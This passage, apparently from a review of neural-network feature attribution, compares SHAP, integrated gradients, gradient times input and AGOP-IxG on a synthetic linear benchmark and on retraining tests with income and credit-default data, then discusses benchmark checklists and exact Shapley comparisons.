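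SHAP probably does better because it averages each feature's coefficient over many regions, which smooths out slopes that the network has only in one small region. Integrated gradients, which average only along a line, fall between SHAP and gradient times input on the linear task. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, goes further by multiplying each gradient by a matrix built from gradients at all the training cases. This strengthens directions that matter throughout the data and removes weak ones, which brings the scores closer to the pattern in the data but further from the formula at the input.

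The benchmark therefore favours methods that use information from beyond the active region. This is an advantage of SHAP over the plain gradient for a scientist who wants to learn about the data. But a method that smooths away an irrelevant feature such as postcode would be worse for an auditor who wants to know whether the network has picked it up.

On real data, the five methods performed almost equally. Using an income dataset and a credit-default dataset, Katakam replaced the features with the highest average scores by their means and retrained the network. The area under the resulting accuracy curve differed by less than 0.01 between the best and worst methods. Because the retrained network can compensate for a lost feature by using correlated ones, this test measures how useful the features are for prediction, not which ones the original network used.

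Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, so that readers can see which assumptions the scores depend on. Benchmarks need a similar checklist, because the way a benchmark defines the correct answer often determines which method scores best.

None of these benchmarks compares exact Shapley values with a trained network's own local coefficients. For small networks, VeriSHAP now makes that comparison feasible.
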